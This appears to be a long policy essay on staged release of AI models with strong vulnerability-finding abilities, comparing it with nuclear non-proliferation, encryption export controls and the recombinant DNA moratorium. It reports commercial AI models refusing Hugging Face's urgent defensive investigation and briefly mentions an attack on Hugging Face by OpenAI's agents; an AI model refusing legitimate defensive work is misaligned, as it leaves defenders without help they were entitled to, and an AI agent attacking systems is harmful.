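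On 5 November OSS Scanner sent 45 reports of security vulnerabilities to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), by the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, says the maintainers confirmed five of them, all of low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities was low partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as one. These reports also don't test the 94.2% figure, since no outside firm had checked them. Even so, 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing, and 11 of the bugs had not been fixed when Stenberg wrote.

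Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them by November, up from 6% in May. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, describes much slower progress. Garrity found only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, while the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. The ledger is a separate record in which Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding before revealing the details, so that outsiders can later check that nobody has altered them. Anthropic withholds many details in the ledger until the disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference, but Garrity is right that the company's records don't agree.

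Garrity also took the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic defines a duplicate there as a finding that matches another of its own, so most of those entries don't show that anyone else found the same flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, likewise concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism is valid and some depends on a misreading.

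Even by the more favourable count, if maintainers continued to patch about 208 flaws every two months, they would need more than three years to deal with the 4,458 they had received but not patched by November. Some of those are trivial and may never need a patch, but the backlog also leaves out confirmed flaws that Anthropic hasn't had the capacity to report and the tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody has reviewed.

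In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average can include only the 75 flaws that had been patched, out of 530 serious ones reported. The slowest cases were still open, so the figure understates how long patching takes. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. In its disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic now promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. This eases the load on volunteers, but it also uses up the time that the restriction was meant to give defenders.

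Companies that repair their own code can move faster than open-source maintainers. Anthropic reports that customers using a scanning product based on Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times what open-source maintainers patched through Anthropic's programme in seven months, although the customers' flaws may have been easier to fix or less serious. Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, had released more than 5,100 security fixes by November, compared with about 100 a month the year before, but outsiders can't tell how many of these came from Mythos Preview.

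A patch protects people only at the last stage, installation, which is easy to overlook. In a launch video that Willison quotes, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic said of several patched flaws that "anyone who runs the software is no longer vulnerable", but that is true only of people who have installed the patches. Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla's patches reach most users quickly. A company that runs thousands of servers usually tests a patch before installing it, and in November it had nearly 1,100 patches from Microsoft alone to consider.

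A flaw in Linux shows how long a repair can take to reach users. Defenders found the flaw first, and Xinyang Ge at Anthropic reported that an attacker could use it to take over some servers without logging in. Linux developers released a four-line repair in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux to businesses, still listed their versions as vulnerable, Hackaday reported. Attackers could therefore have reached a vulnerable machine before its owner had a patch to install. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers with the relevant feature open to the internet, and he was already seeing scans that appeared to be looking for this flaw. Hackaday knew of no large-scale attacks when it published on 6 November.

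### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but restricted some of its uses. The release came in early September, about a month after OpenAI paused the model under its safety procedures, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026). Besides Daybreak Red, OpenAI has a Daybreak Blue tier for defenders. Even with Blue access, Astra refused every task on OpenAI's RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks on remote machines. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for such work, completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and its first users included Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

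OpenAI had also used the model to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In mid-October, an automated system found 2,300 possible flaws and reproduced about 1,700. It then built working attacks for 948, each of which would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,279 per attack. With the same system, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had built 166 working attacks. A working attack is much stronger evidence than a possible flaw, and it gives maintainers a good reason to deal with that flaw first.

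Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. If all 304 were previously unknown, OpenAI had yet to report the other 284 unknown flaws. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying the trade publication CyberScoop, says the owners patched everything, but that is hard to reconcile with other accounts that many repairs were still under way. OpenAI supplied nearly all these figures, and outsiders have verified few of them.

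During the ten days of OpenAI's run, people outside OpenAI who were searching the same code patched more than 100 other kernel flaws of the same type and publicly discussed about 300 more. This is encouraging for Linux users, but it also suggests that OpenAI was not alone in being able to find such flaws.

Mozilla has provided some independent evidence about GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classified as high severity. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mozilla had already hardened the browser with several generations of leading models. So even after defenders fix every flaw that one model can find, the next model may find more. Those fixes still protect users against attackers who have only the earlier model, which may be all that a defender-first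 window can achieve.

The Firefox result also shows that by 5 November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model that could find serious flaws in software Mythos had already examined. This doesn't show that the two models are equal, because code changes over time and different testers set up their searches differently. But Anthropic had predicted in June that competitors would need 6 to 12 months to catch up, and OpenAI had at least come close after five.

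Open-weight models were well behind the strongest American models in the summer's tests, but by November DeepSeek's had come close to OpenAI's best security model on one set of network attacks. None of these tests shows when an open-weight model first matched Mythos Preview in all areas. Defenders may still have had some lead over attackers who depend on open weights in November, seven months after the window opened. By then, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

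### The response to the Hugging Face attack

Restrictions can also hinder defenders who have no time to apply for an exemption. Some researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave defenders worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The clearest example is Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Commercial models refused to analyse the evidence, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

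Hugging Face's security team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack, find traces that would reveal the attackers elsewhere, and identify which passwords and keys they might have obtained. Hugging Face blamed the models' refusals on safeguards that couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, but it didn't name the companies that ran those models. Using GLM-5.2 on its own machines also kept the evidence, which might have included sensitive data, away from any outside company.

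The incident shows that safeguards can block urgent defensive work and that an open-weight model can be good enough to do it instead, but not how often this happens. As Commey notes, nobody measured how long the refusals delayed the team, how quickly a provider could have lifted them, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed to the result. A proper test would give similar teams the same evidence but different models.

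The case is also poor evidence against Glasswing. Hugging Face already had access to the models it struggled with, and it solved the problem with one weaker than Mythos Preview. Safeguards blocked the work, a situation closer to Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and OpenAI's release of Astra. A developer can reduce that problem by approving security teams in advance. Anthropic has a verification programme that removes some safeguards for professionals, but a company that applies on the day of an attack may not get an answer in time. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a tested model on their own machines for work that hosted models won't do, and didn't ask for the safeguards to be removed.

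### Attacks prevented and habits changed

Nobody knows how many attacks Glasswing or Daybreak has prevented. By 9 November Garrity had identified 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in the year, and attackers had exploited only two of the 442. He takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful programme should also result in few exploited flaws, because it aims to repair them before attackers use them. Most flaws also never attract attackers. Of roughly 95,000 published in 2026, only about 200 were on the American government's list of those known to have been exploited.

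Anthropic could learn more from its backlog by choosing at random which unreported, confirmed flaws of equal severity to report first, then counting how many in each group attackers had used. This would require a very large number of flaws. At the rate Garrity found, attackers would exploit about nine out of 2,000, so a programme that halved the danger could be hard to distinguish from luck. It would also be wrong to delay reporting a critical flaw for the sake of an experiment.

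How quickly defenders install patches would be easier to measure. Researchers can often tell remotely which version of a program a server runs, as Hutchins did when he looked for exposed Linux machines. Repeated scans for a sample of flaws found through Glasswing would show how long patches take to reach half, or nine-tenths, of the affected servers. The scans would miss machines inside hospitals and factories that aren't connected to the internet. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-discovered flaws and passes them to the people who can repair them, but it has published no results on how quickly the flaws are repaired.

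Some defenders have already changed how they work. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reported that Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security patches, and many Glasswing partners now use the model to check code before they release it. Shorter cycles would help against flaws found by any model, including future models.

Changes to the design of software could last longer still. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a project in which Claude searched 25 programs for code that is unnecessarily exposed to strangers. In OpenSSH it found 4,500 lines of experimental code that someone could trigger before logging in, even though the feature was switched off. The developers responded with a version in which about a fifth of the program's code can no longer be reached before login. Unlike a patch for one known flaw, this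 change protects users from any undiscovered flaws in that code.

Whether these habits last depends partly on who pays for them. Anthropic has committed $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, in addition to its usage credits for Glasswing, and OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme for public agencies and essential services. Volunteers do much of the remaining work, and they have to read every report to find out whether it matters. Stenberg wrote that the curl project was glad to learn of its bugs but might reconsider taking part in OSS Scanner if the findings stayed as trivial as the first 45.

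## What nuclear weapons and encryption show about lasting control

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to limit access to a capability for a few months, but governments have tried to do this for decades. The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons for four years and has since tried to limit how many countries have them. For about fifty years it also restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Both efforts began long enough ago to show how long they kept the technology from others, what their downsides were and what lasting effects they had.

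### The American monopoly

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted 49 months. Most people in Washington had expected it to last longer. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, American forecasts ranged from two years to never. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reported that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, predicted 20 years, and that President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never manage it. Intelligence agencies considered 1953 the most likely date, but the historian Houghton points out that the Soviet Union needed only half the time they had allowed. By the CIA's own account, the agencies' first estimate, in October 1946, rested on very little evidence.

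Groves was counting on a shortage of uranium ore. He believed that the Soviet Union had too little good ore, and the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's supply. But Soviet engineers got ore from Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany. According to Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, they were using up those deposits very rapidly by November 1950 (Papers Past, *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*).

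Secrecy failed too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the British project and then the American one, offered to spy for the Soviet Union in late 1941. American officials caught several other informants during the war but missed Fuchs, according to a government history published by OSTI. Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, that Fuchs was one of the best informed, and that his spying had saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates that all the Western informants together saved it about two years.

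If those figures are right, perfect secrecy would have extended the monopoly from four years to five or six. The Soviet Union had able physicists of its own, and they knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Closing one route would have delayed a Soviet bomb only until another route succeeded, as in Commey's model of routes to a substitute.

The monopoly also gave the United States little power while it lasted. It had nine nuclear weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, far too few to seriously threaten the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders knew this from the spy Klaus Fuchs. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which draws on the historian David Holloway, American leaders never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. Stalin expected threats and took a harder line on Berlin and Eastern Europe, partly to keep the United States from gaining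 anything politically before he had his own bomb.

MacAskill's argument about small leads holds only if the leader does something permanent before rivals catch up. Some people in the West proposed a preventive war, which might have been such a step, but Truman's government did not start one. The case is therefore evidence against the idea that a lead that looks decisive brings lasting control by itself, though it is weaker evidence about a leader with a larger arsenal or fewer scruples. An AI lead might also grow in a way that the nuclear lead could not, because AI models already help to build their successors, whereas bombs did not help physicists design better bombs.

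### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Under the plan, a new authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions.

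Much of the disagreement was about which steps should come first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Each side rejected the plan that would have left it vulnerable during the transition.

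Binding rules are easiest to write while few actors need to agree, as argued earlier, but only if those actors prefer a common rule to waiting. In 1946, an agreement to control nuclear weapons depended mainly on the United States and the Soviet Union, and they failed to reach one. The United States had the weapon and wanted to keep it until controls worked, while the Soviet Union expected to have it soon and had little reason to accept permanent inferiority.

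Denying nuclear technology to allies also had drawbacks. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, but a 1946 US law ended most nuclear cooperation between the two countries. Britain then developed its own weapon and tested it in 1952. The United States had turned away a partner that could build a bomb without its help, and so had less influence over the British programme than it might have had.

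### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban to prevent the spread he described, so the low number doesn't prove he misjudged the danger.

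The main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and to accept inspections. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Under the treaty, only a country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and has never joined the treaty.

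The treaty's distinction between early and late arrivals is the clearest support in nuclear history for the claim that the order of access decides which rules last. The American monopoly ended within five years, but the distinction is still in force more than half a century later, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. The distinction also fits Trager's observation that arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits the power of the powerful.

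### The bottleneck of fissile material

A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a fast chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%. The amount of feed material required for each kilogram of product is

(x_p − x_w)/(x_f − x_w),

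where x_p, x_f and x_w are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the waste. If the waste still contains 0.3%, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes (90 − 0.3)/(0.711 − 0.3), or about 218 kilograms of natural uranium. International inspectors use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a rough measure of what one bomb requires, which corresponds to about six tonnes of natural uranium.

During the Second World War, the United States enriched most of its uranium in plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One of them, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, was about half a mile long and used a vast amount of electricity. A government could hardly hide a plant like that for long. Gas centrifuges, which separate the uranium by spinning the gas, need far less space and power. A country can fit enough of them for a bomb programme in an ordinary industrial building or under a mountain.

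Enriching uranium to 4% for civilian reactor fuel also completes roughly two-thirds of the separation work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. A country that starts from this fuel instead of natural uranium needs only about 24 kilograms of feed for each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium.

The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan spread this technology further. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European company that enriched uranium for power stations. He took centrifuge designs and suppliers' names back to Pakistan. His network later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea before investigators exposed it in 2003 and 2004. Bombs still required fissile material, but the equipment for making it had become smaller, harder to detect and available on a black market.

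Not all of Khan's customers built a bomb. Libya gave up its programme in 2003. Iran enriched uranium for years without building a weapon, and North Korea's first test used plutonium it had produced in a reactor. So even when the technology spread, other factors affected whether a country built nuclear weapons.

### Why most countries held back

Scholars disagree about why so few countries have nuclear weapons. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, has argued that many countries could build simple centrifuges with little or no foreign help. If he is right, export controls can't be the explanation, and it must depend mostly on what governments want. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that security threats explain only some decisions to build a bomb, and that domestic politics and prestige matter too.

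Alliances probably explain part of the restraint. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had the industry to build a bomb and were under American protection. They also had much to lose by angering the United States, which pressed South Korea to stop a weapons programme in the 1970s. Protection and pressure went together, so it is hard to say which did more.

The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is even harder to isolate, because governments that don't want nuclear weapons have the least reason not to sign it. Comparing members with non-members would therefore make the treaty look effective even if it changed no government's plans. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But inspections gave other members earlier warning than they would otherwise have had, and a country that knows its neighbours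 aren't building bombs has less reason to build one.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller has argued that the threat of American sanctions works mainly by deterring countries from ever starting a nuclear weapons programme. If so, judging sanctions only by the cases where they were imposed, such as Pakistan and North Korea, understates their effect. Suppose 20 governments consider a programme, the threat dissuades 15, and sanctions later stop one of the remaining five. The policy has then stopped 16 of the 20, even though only one in five of the sanctions imposed succeeded.

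A change in a country's interests can also be enough to make it give up or forgo nuclear weapons. South Africa gave up its bombs as its border wars and apartheid government were coming to an end. Sweden seriously studied nuclear weapons and decided against them after a long domestic argument over their cost and usefulness. A norm against using the weapons may have further reduced their appeal.

These explanations can all be partly true, but their relative importance affects where else the policy could work. If it succeeded mainly because of physical scarcity, the lesson applies only to technologies with a similar bottleneck. If alliances and sanctions mattered most, the lesson applies wherever the potential holders are governments that want protection or trade. Trager notes that some critics think one part of the policy, sharing peaceful nuclear technology, backfired by leading some countries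 to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built.

Maintaining this restraint has taken a permanent international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as Kapoor and Narayanan note in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites to delay a country that had not yet built a weapon.

### Encryption as a munition

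American officials treated encryption as a military technology after the Second World War. By the late 1970s academic researchers were publishing new methods, and the government tried and failed to gain legal control over their work. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that the government had much more success controlling products. Exporting an encryption device required a licence for the particular product and customer, which could take months to get, and manufacturers who sold through shops often didn't know who their customers were.

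The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted its use. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one elsewhere was expensive and showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior, so many companies sold the weak version to everybody.

From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export certain encryption products with keys no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a personal computer of the time could find the right one in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computer 2^16, or about 65,000, times as long, which is more than 5,000 years. But if computers double in speed every two years, 32 years of progress cancels out those 16 extra bits. The keys allowed under a fixed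 legal limit therefore offer less protection each year.

Even 40-bit encryption could have been a nuisance to American spies. According to Diffie and Landau, interception equipment had a fraction of a second to select a message for recording, and widespread encryption, however weak, would have made that selection much harder.

Foreign companies supplied substitutes for American encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than at the end of 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. An industry group that campaigned against the controls helped pay for the survey. A 1996 government study had also found that some foreign products were less secure than their makers claimed, but customers usually couldn't tell, so a weak foreign product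 labelled as secure could still take business from an American one.

The controls helped one competitor, the German company Brokat, get into a business much larger than encryption. Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half the European market for internet banking software. By then, encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue.

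### How the controls ended

In 1996 a panel of the National Research Council, most of whose members had security clearances, called widespread use of encryption inevitable in the long run. It still recommended loosening export controls in stages and keeping some of them, whereas Mechanize's founders concluded that only speed remained to be decided. In 1998 the government allowed exports with 56-bit keys, but by then many customers wanted 128 bits. In January 2000 it largely stopped restricting exports by key length. Most customers could then buy products with keys of any length after a technical review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

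The internet had created a huge demand for secure commerce and made software easy to copy. Programmers around the world were working on open-source software, so officials often had no single manufacturer to regulate. After Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad, a grand jury investigated and then dropped the case. MIT Press had printed the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily read, and the government did not challenge its right to sell the book.

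Politics also mattered. In 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded 32 other countries to agree on a common limit. Then evidence emerged that the United States might be using a surveillance network for commercial spying, and European governments turned towards stronger encryption. The American government also bought a lot of software, and its agencies needed better security than exportable products offered.

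Diffie and Landau judge that the policy prevented widespread use of encryption for forty of its fifty years. That delay was much longer than the nuclear monopoly, and it ended much more completely. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey and found that people all over the world could buy encryption products or download them free. The controls seem to have delayed access to encryption for a long time without permanently preventing it, but they also had an unintended effect.

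### Weaknesses that outlived the rules

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on how to encrypt their traffic. Engineers designed the rules for this negotiation in the mid-1990s, while the export controls still applied, so they included deliberately weak "export" modes. One used 512-bit RSA keys. RSA and similar systems need far longer keys than those described above to be equally secure. After 2000, no law required these modes, but many servers still accepted them so that old software would keep working.

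On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website changes the browser's request for normal encryption into a request for the export mode. The server sends a weak key, and because of a bug, many browsers accept it. The attacker then breaks the key and can read or alter the traffic. The government had chosen key sizes that it expected only its own codebreakers to defeat, but *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost of breaking an export key at about $100.

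Logjam, announced two months later, attacks another way of agreeing on keys, called Diffie-Hellman. It exploits a flaw in the rules of the negotiation, so even a browser without bugs could be at risk. Most of the attacker's work depends only on a large prime number that many servers share. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent a week of computing on each of two such primes, after which they could break a connection in about 70 seconds. Of the vulnerable servers, 92% used one of those two primes.

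In March 2016 researchers announced a third attack, DROWN. It exploited SSLv2, an encryption protocol that was current for only about a year in the 1990s. In SSLv2's export mode, a computer sent all but 40 bits of the key unencrypted. A server that still supported SSLv2 could expose modern connections too.

The table gives the share of secure web servers open to each attack. A trusted server is one whose identity certificate browsers accept.

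| Attack and date of scan | All servers | Trusted servers | Servers of the million most popular sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 3 March 2015 | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| FREAK, 10 March 2015 | 11.8% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Logjam, March 2015 | Not given | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN, 1 March 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% |
| DROWN, 26 March 2016 | 28% | 16% | 15% |

The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), who scanned the internet daily. They measure exposure, not attacks, since an attacker also needed a position on the network and a victim with a faulty browser. Even so, more than a third of trusted servers still had a weakness that the law had stopped requiring 15 years earlier. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the export rules before engineers designed the system.

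Once people knew about the problem, they fixed much of it quickly. The share of trusted servers open to FREAK fell to 1.8% within about a year. Threatpost quoted Adrian as saying that about 1% of servers still supported the Diffie-Hellman export mode, and Kotzias (2018) measured a significant decline in the use of all export modes. The restriction's side effect far outlasted the restriction because few people had looked for it. It was not lock-in, because engineers could remove it without anyone's permission.

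AI developers could make a similar mistake by building special modes for particular customer groups and leaving them running. Adrian also concludes that nobody can assign encryption by nationality on a global network. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with the export control order of June 2026.

### Which case AI resembles

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
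| Cost of copying | High, since every bomb needs new fissile material | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for weights, but large models need many chips to run |
| Visible bottleneck | Uranium enrichment or plutonium production | None | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Capable actors | One in 1945, two in 1949, nine today | Makers in at least 35 countries outside the US by 1999 | A few developers at the frontier, with open models months behind |
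| Civilian value | Modest, and separable from the weapon | High | High in most of the economy |
| Speed of improvement | Slow, and old bombs remain dangerous | Fixed key lengths weaken as computers improve | Fast, and a fixed capability gets cheaper |

The nuclear comparison fits best before a model has been trained. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. That supply chain is arguably easier to control than uranium ore, which many countries have. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to track chips relies on this small number of suppliers.

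Trager makes a related argument about controlling autonomous weapons. He accepts that their software is easy to copy, but he thinks that building swarms of them may require the resources of a large state or company. Under his plan, as in the nuclear treaty, a few powers would keep the technology, and countries that gave it up would receive security guarantees. Those powers would then have a reason to stop others from acquiring it. The plan might prevent dangerous, uncontrolled spread, but it would also preserve the kind of privilege that opponents of restricted access fear.

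AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, no input to AI is as easy to withhold as fissile material. Smugglers already move advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with its performance. Export controls can therefore only delay the spread of powerful AI.

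The last of these reasons is the weakest. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and its rivals did not, but its nine bombs gave it little leverage. The number of weapons and the means of delivering them also mattered. Even by the article's account, a future superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like the bomb in the respect that matters most for the long-run outcome.

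Writing after DeepSeek published its cheap reasoning model, Pan and Cheng (2025) object in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that inspectors can't monitor a model that runs on somebody's own computer. This objection applies more strongly to small models than to the most capable ones, since the largest open models still need dozens of linked chips. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo AI controls and leave a society that had relied on them badly prepared.

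After a developer publishes a model's weights, the encryption comparison fits much better. Copies are free, programmers in many countries can improve them, and legal limits mainly affect people who obey the law.

The nuclear record is also hard to apply to AI because alliances, sanctions and inspections worked on governments, which have territory to defend and trade to lose. These tools might persuade a government to limit its own AI companies, and so reduce the number of open models at the frontier. But they give no leverage over a ransomware gang that has already downloaded one. Pan and Cheng therefore propose a tax on developers that rises with a model's potential to help make weapons of mass destruction. Developers could lower their tax by adding safeguards or restricting access. However, the tax would require a reliable way to measure that potential, and a developer in a country outside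 the scheme could still publish its model without paying.

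## What genetic engineering, flu research and GPT-2 show about lasting norms

Governments imposed the controls on nuclear weapons and encryption, but researchers have sometimes held back their own work while they agreed on rules. Biologists did this with genetic engineering in 1974 and with bird flu in 2012, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019. Each delay ended within two years. If rules made during a delay outlast it by decades, the delay may have affected the long-run outcome as well as the timing, unless the same rules would have been adopted without it.

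### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory phoned Berg in June 1971 to ask why. Berg dismissed Pollack's worry at first, then talked to colleagues and dropped the plan a few months later.

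In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. These included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and working with DNA from animal viruses. The group could not enforce its request, but others helped make it effective. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes a supplier of DNA-cutting enzymes that enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for the postponed experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council essentially banned those experiments.

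In February 1975, 153 people, all but 20 of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium. Some feared that calling any experiment hazardous would make the moratorium permanent, while others feared that governments would ban the whole field if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate changed when somebody suggested ranking experiments by risk and applying stricter precautions to the riskier ones.

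*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on the way out and treated the exhaust air. Riskier work also required bacteria and viruses that would struggle to multiply outside a laboratory. Researchers had to postpone a few experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Berg and colleagues wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as people learned more about the risks.

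The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after the letter. An early draft was so much weaker than the Asilomar statement that 48 biologists signed a protest. NIH's advisory committee then tightened it.

### What outlasted the moratorium

NIH soon relaxed most of the restrictions, as Johnson (1982) describes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies. In July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. By then many scientists thought they had exaggerated the danger, and Peterson reports that no recombinant material had escaped from a laboratory.

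The system for making decisions lasted much longer. In 1981 two scientists, one of them David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The next year, NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) confirms that they still are, and that they now also cover synthetic DNA. Each institution must have a biosafety committee to review the work. In *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), NIH proposed abolishing the national advisory committee and leaving approval of gene transfer into people to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had legal authority over it. The committee survived with a smaller role until 2019, when NIH gave it a different job.

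NIH had no legal power to regulate research, but it could withhold grants. Other federal agencies adopted the same guidelines for the work they funded. The government also told the FDA to approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines, which gave private companies a reason to comply. Local governments added their own rules, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, required extra containment and health monitoring.

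It is harder to show that the moratorium caused any of this, because some kind of regulation was probably coming anyway. The National Cancer Institute already had three levels of containment for tumour viruses, which one of the Asilomar working groups borrowed. A British government working party had reported on the hazards a month before the Asilomar meeting. In 1977 and 1978, committees of both houses of the US Congress approved bills to regulate the research, though neither bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

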